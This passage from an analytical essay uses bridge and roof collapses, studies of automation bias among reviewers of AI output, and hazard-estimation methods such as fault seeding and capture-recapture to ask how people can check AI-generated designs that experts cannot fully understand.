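This estimate is crude because it ignores the weight that reached the pier without passing through the sloping member, which lowers the force, and the tension in the steel rods inside that member, which raises it. But it is close enough to cast doubt on any figure below 1,000 kips. FIGG's own model of the finished bridge gave a better figure, about 2,000 kips, and the NTSB could not determine why FIGG had not used it.

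FIGG also overestimated the strength of the joint. Part of the bridge's weight pressed the joint together and helped it resist sliding. A cautious designer assumes that such helpful forces are smaller than expected, but FIGG multiplied this one by 1.25, as if it were a harmful load. Partly as a result, the reinforcing steel crossing the joint measured 4.8 square inches, about 13 square inches less than it needed.

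FIGG disputes this account. Equipment World reported that FIGG's consultants built full-scale copies of the joint and concluded that the fundamental cause was the builders' failure to roughen the concrete surface. The NTSB replied that even a roughened joint would have been too weak. FIGG's calculations had assumed a rough surface, but its drawings of this joint did not specify one. A reviewer who compared the calculations with the drawings could therefore have found a serious fault, whichever explanation is correct.

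Florida required an independent review because the bridge type was new. FIGG had planned to have another of its own offices do the review until the state insisted on a separate firm. Louis Berger offered to do it for $110,000 in ten weeks. After two competitors bid $85,000 and $63,000, Louis Berger agreed to do the same work for $61,000 in seven weeks.

Louis Berger's engineer modelled the finished bridge as one structure. He did not analyse the joints or the stages of construction. He later said that he had suggested checking the joints but that the designer had not agreed to the time and money. The contract still covered the full scope, and he certified that the plans met all requirements. His model may well have contained the force in the last sloping member. If it did, he could have calculated the sliding force with one line of trigonometry.

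Louis Berger was not qualified for this work either. In 2013, the state had turned down its application to review complex concrete bridges because its engineers had not documented enough experience. The state's website mistakenly listed the firm as qualified, and neither FIGG nor the state checked the original records. Thirty-seven people from the university, the state and other public bodies reviewed the plans, but the state's structures office did no calculations because it relied on the independent review. State engineers had nearly found the error in 2016, when they told FIGG to pay particular attention to sliding forces at the joints. FIGG answered that it would verify the stresses in the final design.

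### Nineteen days of cracks

On 24 February 2018, workers removing the supports under the new span heard a loud noise and found cracks at the joint. The cracks grew sharply on 10 March, after the crew set the span over the road and released the tension in the rods inside the last sloping member. Some eventually became well over half an inch wide, more than 40 times what engineers usually accept. In emails and a voicemail, FIGG repeatedly said the cracks were not a safety issue.

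On the morning of 15 March, FIGG's engineer of record inspected the joint and remarked that the cracks looked worse in person than in photographs. He then met with the university, the state, the builder and the inspection firm and assured them that there was no safety concern. The inspection firm asked for an outside review of the repair plan, but preparations for the first step, tightening the rods again, had already begun.

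FIGG considered retightening the rods a return to an earlier condition, so nobody reviewed it as a change. But the bridge now rested on different supports, and the joint had already begun to slide. Tightening the rods also pushed the joint outwards 1.6 times as hard as it pressed the joint together. The span fell just after the crew finished, with six lanes of the road still open.

Several of the organisations at the meeting could have stopped the work or asked for the road to be closed. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, wrote that each apparently reasoned that if the engineer of record approved, all must be well. WLRN's *Street Should Have Closed before FIU Bridge Collapse, Feds Say* (2019) reported that federal investigators concluded the engineers in charge should have shut the road. The state's transport department later agreed that it should have been closed, according to the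 Miami Herald.

### A roof that sagged twice as far as predicted

Engineers in Hartford, Connecticut, used a computer analysis to dismiss warnings about the roof of the city's Civic Center. The roof was a steel frame of 300 by 360 feet on four supports, an unusual design meant to save money. *Another Look at Hartford Civic Center Coliseum Collapse* (Martin and Delatte, 2001) describes how the engineers relied on this advanced analysis to confirm that the design was safe.

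Inspectors reported excessive sagging in the Hartford stadium's frame while it was still on the ground. After jacks lifted it into place, it sagged twice as far as the computer predicted. The engineers replied that some difference between theory and reality was to be expected. When a subcontractor could not fit panels to the distorted frame, the project manager told him to deal with the problem or take responsibility for the delay, so he cut some of the supports and remade others. Members of the public also complained, and Engineers Ireland's *Hartford stadium collapse* recounts that the designers defended their work again when the city asked about it.

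The roof collapsed under snow at 4:19 a.m. on 18 January 1978, a few hours after 5,000 people had watched a basketball game beneath it. Nobody was hurt. The total load was about half what the roof should have been able to carry.

Lev Zetlin Associates, the firm that investigated for the city, concluded that the roof had begun to fail as soon as it was complete. The main problem was *buckling*, in which a slender bar under compression bends sideways. This happens at a force of about

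F = π²EI / L²,

where E is the stiffness of the steel, I depends on the shape of the bar's cross-section, and L is the distance between braces. The design called for a brace every 15 feet along the top bars, but the outer ones had effective bracing only every 30 feet. Doubling L divides F by four. The bars also had a cross-shaped section, which gives a low value of I for the amount of steel. The investigators calculated that some outer bars were overloaded by 852%.

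The computer model could not have shown this, because it left out the intermediate members that were supposed to brace the bars. Other investigators blamed twisting of the bars or a faulty weld at the scoreboard, and the designers rejected the city's findings. The parties settled out of court, so no judge decided between these explanations. But a frame that sags twice as far as its model predicts is evidence against the model, whichever part failed first. The American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE, 2020) later called it incredible that the engineers had not investigated the sagging.

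### What gets worse when nobody can check by hand

In all three projects, no one was clearly responsible for the part that failed. At Hartford, the work was split into five contracts, and the construction manager refused to pay for a structural engineer on site. After the Florida collapse, the NTSB recommended that reviewers of such bridges check the forces at every joint. This is sensible for a bridge, whose joints are easy to count. The tangled ventilator core has no such list of parts, so its reviewers could instead divide the work by hazard, with one named person responsible for establishing where the water goes and another for measuring the noise.

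Late changes are probably much more dangerous when experts cannot explain the design, because nobody can tell a trivial change from a fatal one, even if they think to ask. By contrast, an engineer who thinks to ask about the second rod at the Hyatt can work out its effect in two lines of calculation. If a supplier of the ventilator core wants to join two of its walls with glue instead of a weld, the only safe course is to repeat every test that the joint could affect, and the reviewers may not know which tests those are. Manufacturers will be tempted to call such a change a like-for-like replacement, much as FIGG called its repair a return to an earlier condition.

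Independence is also harder to achieve. Florida's rules called for a different program and method from the designer's. Louis Berger used different software, but didn't examine the joints with it. The four federal engineers did examine the joints, and their results agreed to within about 2%. A second simulation of a superhuman design could be just as useful, but there would be no hand calculation to expose an error that both simulations share.

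Florida also required a reviewing firm to employ three engineers with at least five years' experience designing complex concrete bridges. No firm could meet a similar rule for a truly new kind of design unless the rule accepted experience with other kinds.

Warning signs need not be harder to recognise in a design that experts cannot fully understand, because reviewers can still compare predictions with measurements. The Hartford roof sagged twice as far as predicted, but confident experts explained the difference away, as engineers also did with the alarming results for the space shuttle Columbia. Experts might be less likely to do this with a design they do not understand, since they could not honestly claim to know that a crack in it was harmless. But they could also come to expect odd behaviour from such designs and dismiss it. It would be safer to agree before construction that work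 stops if a measurement differs from the prediction by, say, 20%, and that the designer cannot waive the rule.

A missed error may also do more harm. Martin and Delatte quote the engineer Henry Petroski, who argued in 1985 that computers let designers make every part as light as possible, which leaves little room for mistakes. The Florida bridge supports this point. The federal engineers calculated that the joint at the southern end was even more overloaded than the one that failed, but it held because the concrete around it happened to be thicker. An optimiser set to save material would have removed that concrete, since no calculation showed it was needed.

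### Reforms and their effects

Each collapse led to new rules or proposals. After the Hyatt disaster and other failures, a congressional committee suggested that building codes require structural inspections of critical components, and the International Building Code now requires them. Hartford's building department had skipped the outside review it usually required for large projects, and the city's investigators thought it would probably have found the errors. Connecticut later required outside review for certain buildings.

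In July 2019, Florida passed a law that requires the state to review the plans of any transport project on, over or under its roads, whoever pays for it. The NTSB also recommended that reviewing firms prove their qualifications with a letter from the state. It advised those responsible for a bridge under construction to close the bridge and the road below as soon as structural cracks appear, and to keep both closed until supports carry the bridge's full weight.

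It is hard to say how many collapses these reforms have prevented, because a prevented collapse leaves little trace. The best evidence on compulsory outside review is discouraging, since Florida already required it in 2016 and the bridge still fell. Although one failure does not make such reviews useless, this one suggests that requiring outside review achieves little if the designer chooses the firm and negotiates the fee, and nobody confirms what the reviewer checked.

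Rules about stopping work look more promising, because engineers have sometimes stopped in time without them. When a pier of an unfinished bridge in Clearwater, Florida, cracked severely in 2004, the engineer of record and the inspectors ordered emergency bracing and counterweights. They could recognise the danger from the cracks without first finding an error in the design.

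## Automation bias among reviewers

At Hartford, engineers trusted a computer's prediction even though the roof was visibly sagging. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output and stop looking for what it left out. It leads to *errors of commission*, in which a person follows a machine's wrong advice despite evidence against it, and *errors of omission*, in which a person misses a problem because the machine did not report it.

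Suppose a language model drafts the hazard list for the tangled ventilator core. If the draft wrongly states that the core dries within an hour, and reviewers cancel the weighing test because of it, they make an error of commission. If the draft leaves out noise and the reviewers don't think of it either, they make an error of omission. A human-blind design system gives no advice about safety, so reviewers who trust it too much will mostly make errors of omission.

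### An experiment with eighty students

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found both errors in a simple flight simulator, reported in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Eighty students steered a symbol towards a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Over eight trials, 100 events required them to press a button. Half the students had a computerised monitor that announced events and recommended responses. The researchers told these students that the monitor could make mistakes but that the gauges and the map were always right. The monitor failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction at six others.

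In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka writes that students with the monitor missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six. Students with the monitor also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, though they could have caught each one by checking the gauges or the map. Almost a quarter of them followed all six. On average, students with the monitor underestimated it, guessing that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%.

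The monitor still improved the students' total score. On the 88 events it handled correctly, students with the monitor gave about 83 correct responses and students without it gave about 72. This gain of 11 outweighed a loss of about six on the remaining 12 events. The monitor is therefore worth having if every event matters equally, but in a safety review one missed hazard can matter more than all the other events.

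### Professionals checking a machine's work

Students in a simulator have little at stake, so experiments with professionals are more informative. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) describes the one closest to an engineering review. The researchers planted 48 defects in small programs and asked 29 professional developers to review them. Developers who worked without help found a median of 50% of the defects. The median was the same for those who started from a ChatGPT review, which already identified 42% of the defects on average. They saved no time and mostly focused on the lines that ChatGPT had commented on. As a group, they commented on 371 different lines, compared with 484 for the unaided developers.

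That version of ChatGPT used GPT-4, and current models are much better at finding defects. But reviewers' attention also narrowed when the review they received was excellent. In a third version of the task, the researchers gave developers a review that listed every planted defect and told them an AI had written it. These developers commented on 407 lines, still fewer than those who worked without help.

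A newer engineering experiment is more reassuring. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed human-written code, some of it falsely labelled as AI-written. The practitioners scanned the falsely labelled code as thoroughly as the rest and looked at it for longer, by up to 60% for the more complex code. However, the researchers did not measure whether the practitioners found the faults in the code.

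Researchers have tested automation bias more directly in medicine. NEJM Clinician summarises a trial in which 44 physicians diagnosed six fictitious patients and could consult ChatGPT. The researchers had inserted serious errors into ChatGPT's suggestions for a randomly chosen group of the physicians. That group scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning, even though every physician in the trial had completed a 20-hour course on AI.

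In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether more than a quarter of the cells in a tissue sample were cancerous, then saw an AI system's estimate. In 560 assessments, they changed their answer to agree with the AI's estimate 67 times. Of these changes, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 (about 7% of all assessments) replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

Whether reviewers correct an AI's mistake may also depend on the kind of mistake. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed teachers in Greece a deliberately wrong grade and told them that either a colleague or an AI had given it. According to Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, more than 1,300 teachers took part. They corrected lenient grades about equally often whether they thought a colleague or an AI had given them, but were less likely to correct a harsh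 grade if they thought it came from an AI. One of the researchers suggests that people take strictness as a sign of competence. If design reviewers do the same, they could place too much trust in a hazard list because it is full of stern warnings about minor hazards.

Withholding a machine's uncertain predictions may not solve the problem of automation bias. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that withholding them from clinicians reduced the harm from automation bias overall, but that the clinicians missed more true cases. They may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong.

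Experts seem to resist automation bias better when they do their own jobs. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used paid online participants with no stake in the task. All four studies without the bias tested experts on realistic tasks, and the effects were much weaker in the studies that did find it under those conditions. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reported a randomised trial in which cardiologists who supervised a language model usually noticed when it made things up, and the cardiologists and the model together made fewer errors overall.

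This is good evidence that human supervision can work, but it may not extend to superhuman designs. A cardiologist can look at a scan and see that it does not show the abnormality the model reported. An engineer has no similar way to check the parts of a design that experts cannot understand. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to a machine more as its output becomes harder to verify, and that non-specialists agree with wrong output more often than specialists do. When no expert can explain a design, all of its reviewers are in the position of non-specialists.

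### Trust earned on the wrong task

A superhuman design system also deserves some trust when it performs well. Suppose it has designed 200 ventilator cores and all of them recovered as much heat as intended. By the rule of three, probably fewer than 1.5% of its cores fall short on heat recovery. If nobody measured spores, the same 200 cores provide no evidence about mould. Reviewers would need to keep the system's safety record separate from its performance record, and people probably don't do this well.

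*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment that shows how little success it takes to build trust. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the product seem credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. These figures do not predict what happens in hospitals, because the product did not exist and the researchers chose its error rate. But the product's early successes were at least on the same task as its later errors, whereas a design's success at recovering heat is much weaker evidence that it will prevent mould.

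People usually learn when to doubt a machine by catching its mistakes, but their objections to a superhuman design will often be wrong. An engineer might think one branch of a heat exchanger core is pointless, block it, and find that heat recovery drops by four percentage points. After a few such mistakes, the engineer may hesitate to say that another branch looks damp. If mould takes three years to appear there, it would come too late to restore the engineer's confidence in raising concerns.

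Even an obvious mistake might not correct reviewers' excessive trust. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) had 577 people work with an AI that drew diagrams and made errors at different rates. People used it less after seeing more errors, but errors on easy tasks did not reduce use significantly more than errors on hard ones. If a design system placed a sharp edge beside a ventilator's filter, that would strongly suggest that it does not account for the risk of cut fingers. Reviewers who reacted like these participants would count the edge as one more mistake and overlook this broader flaw.

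### The competence shadow

In March 2026, an independent researcher in Canada put the effects of AI assistance on safety analysis into a mathematical model. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, considers engineers who read an AI system's hazard analysis before doing their own. The *competence shadow* is the resulting narrowing of their thinking, which hides hazards that they would have found alone. Four mechanisms produce it, and each leaves the engineers with only a fraction of their ability to find what the AI missed:

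| Mechanism | What happens | Fraction left in Siddique's example |
|---|---|---|
| Scope framing (α) | The AI's categories limit which hazards come to mind | 0.8 |
| Attention allocation (β) | Engineers spend most of their effort checking the AI's list | 0.3 |
| Confidence asymmetry (η) | Engineers doubt, and sometimes drop, hazards that the AI did not list | 0.7 |
| Time compression (γ) | Managers shorten the schedule because the AI finished in minutes | 0.6 |

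Let q_AI be the share of hazards that the AI finds, q_h the share that an engineer working alone would find, and k the number of engineers who review the AI's list. When the AI goes first, the expected share of hazards found is

Q = q_AI + (1 − q_AI) × [1 − (1 − αβηγ × q_h)^k].

In a hypothetical product with 100 hazards, an AI finds 65 and an engineer working alone would find 85. Of the 35 hazards the AI misses, the engineer would normally find about 30. Scope framing reduces this number to 24, attention allocation then reduces it to 7, confidence asymmetry to 5, and time compression to 3. Together, the AI and the engineer find 68 hazards, 17 fewer than the engineer would have found alone.

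Siddique chose the four fractions as plausible illustrations and states that nobody has measured them in safety engineering. The experiment by Tufano and colleagues allows a rough check. ChatGPT's review contained 42% of the planted defects. If the developers kept all of these and ended with 50%, they found 8 of every 58 defects that it had missed, or 14%. Without help they found 50%, so they kept about 28% of their usual ability, compared with the 17% obtained by multiplying Siddique's first three fractions. The true loss in the experiment may have been smaller than this, because the defects that ChatGPT missed may also have been harder for people to find. The model therefore seems right about the direction of the effect but may exaggerate its size.

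A good enough AI removes the problem. By the formula, letting the AI go first in the example does no harm once it finds about 84 of the 100 hazards. (Siddique gives 74, apparently through an arithmetic error.) Current models may well find that share of ordinary software defects, but nobody knows what share of the hazards they find in an unfamiliar physical design.

Siddique compares four ways of dividing the work:

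| Who does what | Hazards found in Siddique's example |
|---|---|
| The AI analyses first and people review its list | 68% |
| People and the AI analyse separately, then a lead analyst merges the lists | 88% |
| People do the analysis and the AI handles formatting and cross-references | 84% |
| People analyse first, then ask the AI what they missed | 90% |

The comparison is not entirely fair, because the 88% is for three engineers and the 68% is for only one. With three reviewers, the AI-first method would reach 73%. The 90% also depends on people having all the time they need for their first analysis. If time pressure reduced their ability by 15%, it would fall to 81%, below the 85% that one engineer finds alone, while separate analysis would still reach 87%. The model provides a fairly good reason not to let the AI go first, but it doesn't show which alternative is best.

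### Remedies

The model supports having reviewers write their own hazard list before they see the machine's. Tufano and colleagues reached a similar conclusion and suggested showing developers the automated review only after they had submitted their own. This should protect reviewers' attention, but it does not stop them from changing their minds afterwards. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, the experts made their own estimates first and still abandoned 38 correct answers. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compared West Point with the general public, found that people switched from their own initial answer to an AI's wrong one at rates of 9.0% and 3.9% in its two samples. A simple precaution is to lock the first list, so that the machine's output can add hazards to it but nobody can remove one without a test result or a written reason.

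Reviewers may dislike this order of work. In a field experiment at the Swedish company WirelessCar, *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) found that developers generally preferred to have the AI's review up front, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was.

Asking the machine for explanations is a less reliable remedy. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. Reviewers can use an explanation more safely if they test its predictions, for example by blocking a branch of the core.

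Holding people accountable has had mixed results. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested professional pilots in simulated flights and found that making them accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more often and make fewer errors. But they may have been more careful people already, so this does not show that a company can make reviewers feel accountable by putting their names on a form. Some pilots also remembered seeing confirming signals that had never appeared, which suggests that a reviewer's sincere claim to have checked something is weak evidence that they did.

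Skitka tested several other simple remedies on 144 students in the same flight simulator. Adding a second crew member made no difference. Neither did telling students they must verify the monitor's advice, or putting the word "Verify" beside each message. Explaining automation bias to students beforehand reduced errors of commission from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but had no effect on errors of omission. This is discouraging for design review, where omissions matter most. After a warning, people know to check the machine's advice, but they have nothing to check when it gives none. Reviewers would do better with an independent list of questions, such as one built from everything that crosses the ventilator's boundary.

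There is little evidence for rotating reviewers. Siddique conjectures that the shadow is strong at first, weakens as engineers learn the AI's limits, and may return as they become complacent. If so, moving reviewers to another system every few months could remove them just as they have learned what to distrust. Bringing in one newcomer at a time might be better.

The evidence for reducing reviewers' workloads is somewhat stronger. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure did not make experts abandon correct answers more often, but it made their errors larger. More time would therefore make errors smaller, but it would not remove the bias. It would also let reviewers search for hazards instead of only checking a list. Few reviewers can search this way when the number of designs doubles.

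### Twice the output with no larger share of reversals

The best evidence that less human review can be harmless comes from a software company that has gone through such a doubling. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of its developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company told them to double their output with AI. By April 2026, the average active developer submitted 44 changes a month, up from 21 in early 2025.

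Total changes rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. Automated review grew from 19% to 84%. Yet the share of changes that developers later undid fell slightly, because the number of undone changes per developer grew more slowly than the number of changes. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

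Code reviewers face similar pressure. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations and found that people reviewed AI-written changes less often than other changes, by a median of 8 percentage points. By June 2026, reviewers were writing less than half as many comments per line as in early 2024, even on changes with no trace of AI.

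He and colleagues interpret their result as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but say they cannot rule out some loss of quality. Not every defect leads to a revert, and developers may have labelled mainly safer changes as AI-written. Even if the share of changes that fail stays steady, the total number of failures rises as output grows. For hazardous products, the number of people harmed could grow in the same proportion.

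The result applies only partly to physical hazards. Developers revert a change when somebody notices a problem and traces it to that change, often while the software is running. A family that develops a cough in the ventilator's third year is unlikely to suspect its core. A low recall rate in the first year would therefore be much weaker evidence of safety than a low revert rate. Recalls are also slower than reverts. A developer can undo a change in minutes, but recalling a hundred thousand cores may take months and would not undo the illness.

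It carries over best to hazards that a quick, automatic test can reveal. If a machine weighs every core after a humid run, reviewers lose little by not studying the weights and can spend the time on hazards that nobody has a test for. The software company did not use its reviewers this way. The typical reviewer wrote about as many reviews with comments as before, roughly three a month, and handled most of the extra work by approving changes without comment.

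## Estimating how many hazards a review has missed

When a design is approved without comment, a company can't tell whether the reviewer checked it thoroughly or barely looked at it, so the company has to estimate what share of hazards its reviews catch. Software engineers have worked on this problem since the 1970s, mainly by planting known defects and by comparing the defects that reviewers find separately.

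### Planting known hazards

In *fault seeding*, someone adds known hazards to designs before the review and counts how many the reviewers find. Suppose a colleague outside the review team hides one hazard in each of 40 ventilator designs and mixes them with the ordinary submissions. If the reviewers find 30, their catch rate for these hazards is 30/40 = 75%. Because 40 is a small sample, the true rate could be anywhere from about 60% to 86%.

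The company can use the catch rate to estimate how many hazardous designs its reviewers missed. If they stop 18 genuinely hazardous designs out of 1,000, a catch rate of 75% implies that there were 18 / 0.75 = 24, so 6 got through. At the ends of the range, the estimate is 3 or 12.

This calculation is valid only if the real hazards are about as hard to find as the planted ones. Suppose 30 of the planted hazards were sharp edges and 10 were damp pockets, and reviewers found 29 of the edges and one of the pockets. Their overall score is still 75%, but their catch rate for damp pockets is 10%. If the real hazards are all damp pockets, stopping 18 designs implies that 162 got through.

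Planted defects are often too easy to find. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) reports that Mills proposed seeding software with defects in 1972, and that Musa and colleagues objected in 1984 that planted defects are much easier to find than natural ones. Reviewers may also search harder if they know they are being tested. A company can reduce this second problem by planting a few hazards throughout the year, so that any design might contain one.

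### Comparing two reviewers' lists

The other method, *capture–recapture*, comes from biology. To estimate how many fish live in a lake, biologists catch some, mark them, release them and later catch more. If half of the second catch is marked, the first catch was probably about half of all the fish in the lake.

Now suppose reviewers A and B examine a design separately. A finds 20 hazards, B finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. B found 10 of A's 20 hazards, or 50%. If B is equally good at finding the hazards that A missed, then B's 15 hazards are 50% of the total, N. In symbols,

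10 / 20 = 15 / N, so N = 20 × 15 / 10 = 30.

The two lists contain 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different hazards, so an estimated 5 of the 30 remain unfound. The formula fails if the lists have nothing in common, because it then divides by zero. El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, recommend a correction by Chapman that avoids this:

N = (20 + 1) × (15 + 1) / (10 + 1) − 1 = 29.5.

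Neither version can account for hazards that both reviewers lack the knowledge to find. Suppose the design has another 30 hazards that involve mould, and neither reviewer knows anything about mould. Their lists stay the same, so the estimate is still 30 when the true total is 60. The overlap-based estimate for the London blood-thinner service likewise could not account for the needle injuries that both teams overlooked.

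The estimate is also too low when some hazards are merely harder to find than others. Let p be the chance that a reviewer finds a particular hazard, and assume that it is the same for both reviewers. On average, each finds N × mean(p) hazards, and both find N × mean(p²) of the same ones. The formula then gives approximately

estimate = N × mean(p)² / mean(p²).

Any variation in difficulty pulls the estimate below N, because the mean of the squares then exceeds the square of the mean. El-Emam and Laitenberger simulated documents with 30 defects. In one case, each reviewer had a 72% chance of finding each of the 10 easy defects and an 8% chance of finding each of the 20 hard ones. Two reviewers found about 12 defects between them, and the formula typically gave a total of 13. They would have concluded that they had missed one defect, when they had missed about 18.

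### How the estimates performed in tests

Briand and colleagues tested several formulas on real inspections. Software professionals at NASA had searched requirements documents for between 15 and 29 defects that the researchers already knew about. The researchers formed every possible team of a given size from these inspectors and compared each team's estimate with the true number. The table gives the median error:

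| Formula | Two inspectors | Three inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| Assumes equal inspectors and equally difficult defects | −36% | −28% |
| Lets inspectors differ (the formula derived above) | −45% | −34% |
| Lets defects differ in difficulty (the "jackknife") | −52% | −28% |

Briand and colleagues considered errors above 20% too large for practical use, and concluded that a company needs at least four inspectors. For four or more, they recommended the jackknife. They also tried multiplying each team's estimate by a factor based on past errors. This brought the median error close to zero, but the estimates for two inspectors became so scattered that they were still not useful. Estimates that had been far too low remained too low, and accurate ones became too high.

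El-Emam and Laitenberger were more optimistic about using two inspectors, because a company may only need to decide whether to review a document again. If inspectors have found 20 of 30 defects and the company requires them to find at least 57%, an estimate of 24 defects is wrong but still leads to the right decision. In their simulations, Chapman's formula led to better decisions than the usual practice of never reviewing again. But in the case with 20 hard defects, the inspectors would seem to have found more than 80% of the defects, and the company would approve a document with 18 still in it.

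Asking inspectors what share of the defects they think they have found may work better. Briand and colleagues cite a study in which the median error of such guesses was zero. The inspectors probably had a good idea of how many defects such documents usually contain, but nobody has comparable experience with a superhuman design.

### Twenty-seven programs that failed together

Capture–recapture assumes that a hazard found by one reviewer is no more or less likely to be found by the other. The best-known test of a similar assumption concerns *N-version programming*, in which several people write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. If the versions fail independently, a wrong majority should be very rare.

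*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports on 27 versions of a missile-defence program. Students at two American universities wrote them from the same specification, with instructions not to discuss the work. Each version had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million random inputs. Six versions never failed on those inputs, and the worst failed on about 1% of them.

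Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates from these failure rates that two or more versions should have failed on the same input about 127 times if the failures were independent. They did so 1,255 times, and eight versions failed together on two of the inputs. One program from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and a program from California failed on all of them. The Californian program failed on fewer than one input in 1,000 overall, so the expected number of shared failures would be less than one if the two programs failed independently.

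About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. For example, several students had to check whether three points lay on a straight line by measuring an angle. They remembered that the angle could be 0 degrees but forgot that it could be 180. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group also made mistakes that others made.

Supporters of N-version programming, led by Algirdas Avizienis at UCLA, blamed the method, arguing that the students had worked too casually, on too small a problem and with too little testing. In UCLA's own experiment, programmers removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair was identical. Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that counting identical faults does not settle the question, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They also pointed out that a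 NASA-led group, which included one of their critics, had since tested other programs and reached the same conclusion. Cai, Lyu and Vouk, who evaluated a later project, still called the matter "a debatable topic" in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*.

A repeat of the experiment with AI programmers supports Knight and Leveson's finding. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original specification to AI coding agents built on 23 models, and the agents wrote programs in three languages. Of the 48 programs that passed the entry tests, two or more failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many of the programs made the same geometrical mistake, drawing a circle through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. Changing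 the model or the language did not remove the shared failures.

Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority vote of three. However, one very poor program accounts for more than half of all the single-program failures, and without it the single-program average is only 173. Extra versions, and probably extra reviewers, are therefore good at correcting mistakes peculiar to one of them but much less good at correcting a mistake that most of them make.

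### Choosing reviewers who miss different things

An invented example shows how much the choice of reviewers matters. Suppose a ventilator has 50 mechanical hazards and 50 biological ones. An engineer finds 90% of the mechanical hazards and 10% of the biological ones, and a microbiologist does the reverse. Assume that, within each kind, reviewers find hazards independently of each other.

| Review team | Hazards found, out of 100 | Total estimated from the overlap |
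|---|---|---|
| Two engineers | 59 | 61 |
| One engineer and one microbiologist | 91 | 278 |

It would take 17 engineers to find as many hazards as the mixed pair. But two engineers would estimate that they had missed only 2 hazards, and the mixed pair would estimate 187. The pair that finds the most hazards gives the worst estimate because specialists rarely find the same ones. A company that can afford four reviewers could use two from each specialty and apply the formula separately to each specialty. This gives the right total in this example, but only because every hazard belongs to one of the included specialties.

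Evidence from software inspection also suggests that adding similar people has limited value. El-Emam and Laitenberger describe a controlled experiment in which two inspectors found clearly more defects than one did, but four found only slightly more than two did.

Reviewers also have to differ in ways that affect what they notice. Knight and Leveson's students attended universities 3,000 miles apart and still made the same mistakes. For the ventilator, it would help if the reviewers differed in training (an engineer and a microbiologist), tools (a simulation and a set of scales) or information (the drawings and a technician's repair records). Two AI reviewers built on the same model might not differ in any of these ways.

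A company can plant known hazards in a design to check whether its reviewers miss different ones. Suppose reviewers A and B each miss 12 of 40 planted hazards. If their misses are independent, they should both miss about 3 or 4 of the same hazards (12 × 12 / 40 = 3.6). If they both miss the same 10, B adds only 2 hazards to A's list, and the company should look for a different second reviewer.

### A fair test for superhuman designs

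Real hazards that earlier reviewers overlooked are better test material than invented ones. In two of the document types that Briand and colleagues used, the defects had been found later in development, and researchers had put them back. A ventilator manufacturer could collect hazards that emerged only in long tests or from customers' complaints. Hospitals have similar records. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) checked two teams' lists of possible failures against the hospital's incident reports. Such records include only harms that somebody noticed and reported, so cut fingers would appear in them more often than slow lung disease.

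Planting a hazard is harder in a design that nobody understands. If an engineer adds a damp pocket to the tangled core by hand, it may look different from the surrounding channels and be easy to spot. The manufacturer could instead have the design system create the hazard, by removing the penalty for retained water and generating several hundred cores. The manufacturer would then build the most promising ones and weigh them after a humid run to see which had retained water. Reviewers would receive the designs of both wet and dry cores, without the weights, and say which they would reject. The dry cores are needed because a reviewer who rejected every design would otherwise score 100%.

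The set should contain enough hazards of each kind to estimate a separate catch rate for each. Even if reviewers find all 30 damp pockets, their true miss rate could still be as high as 10%, by the rule of three. The manufacturer should not choose the set or reuse it, since reviewers would learn what to look for. Whoever runs the test also needs a complete record of the planted hazards, so that no design containing one goes into production.

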